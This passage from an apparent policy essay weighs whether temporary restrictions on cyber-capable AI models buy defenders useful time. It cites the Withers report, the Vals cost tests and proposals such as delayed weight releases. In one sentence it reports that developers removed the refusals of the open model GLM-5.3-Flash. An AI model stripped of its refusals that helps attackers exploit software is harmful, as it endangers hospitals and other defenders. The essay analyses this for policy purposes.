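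Some people who accept that the head start is short still think it is worth having. A week after the release of GLM-5.3-Flash, jyn (2026) wrote in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* that Glasswing and Daybreak "are running out of time". GLM-5.3-Flash runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000, and other developers had already removed its refusals. jyn proposed using the best closed models to find and fix flaws across the industry while those models were still ahead.

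A short gap also limits the harm a restriction does to the researchers it excludes. If an equivalent open model arrives after five months, an excluded researcher waits five months at most, provided she can afford to run that model. The restriction harms her more if the developer keeps it in place after the open model arrives, because attackers then have a capability she may still lack.

The futility argument is therefore strongest against permanent restrictions. It is much weaker against restricting each new capability for a few months, because closed models keep reaching levels that open ones have not matched. GPT-6 Cyber's Firefox findings suggest that a new head start can help even with software that defenders have already scanned. A developer that uses temporary restrictions has to keep checking what open models can do and loosen its limits when they catch up.

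### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The case for buying time assumes that defenders will use it better than attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains why they may not. Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. Older AI tools helped defenders by monitoring large networks and responding quickly, but more advanced AI may help attackers more.

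One of Withers's reasons is that if the best models are expensive to run, a hospital can't afford to use them on every program it owns, while a gang can spend its whole budget on one program. Open models have weakened this argument. In the Vals tests, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks this price difference gives defenders a strong incentive to use open models. The lower prices also let poorer criminals attack more targets.

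Another reason is that attackers can tolerate mistakes. If a gang's exploit crashes a server, the gang can try another, but the hospital has to test each patch first because a faulty one could crash patient monitors and kill people. This testing makes h longer for defenders, and a better model doesn't remove the need for it.

Withers also expected AI to carry out whole attacks at machine speed, without human involvement. In September 2025 he thought models were only beginning to be able to do this, and the Zero Energy result suggests that they have advanced a long way since. But according to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

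Withers concludes that the balance between attackers and defenders varies between tools and depends partly on decisions about research and release. The browser experiments fit this view. The same model succeeded against Firefox for $1,000 but failed against Chrome at 100 times the cost, so the advantage can depend heavily on how a product is built and updated.

### Proposals to lengthen the gap or use it better

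A company that alone restricts its model loses sales, and a competitor can end the benefit of the restriction at any time by releasing a similar model. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. If several developers followed such a rule, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their limits.

Governments could try to make developers act together. In August the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, according to Axios. A rule that covered only American companies would leave out Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which made the open models that have come closest to the frontier in these tests. Withers wants the United States to put more resources into enforcing its AI export controls, which could slow Chinese developers if they lack processors. He also wants AI developers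 to protect their models better, since a thief who published stolen weights would immediately end the developer's head start. AISI says that no current approach guarantees the safety of open models, but that combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access could reduce the risk.

Developers of open models could instead agree to hold back the weights for a fixed period while defenders use the hosted version. Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. In the illustrative example with h at six months, an extra two weeks would lower the share of open flaws from 78% to 76%, and two months would lower it to 72%. Reducing h from six months to four, with no extra delay, would lower it to 71%.

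Software makers can work on h without an agreement between AI companies or between the US and Chinese governments. Withers recommends government investment in AI research that favours defence, which could include tools that write and test patches. After the Firefox experiment, Epoch AI urged software makers to deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them. It also advised them not to publish fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine.
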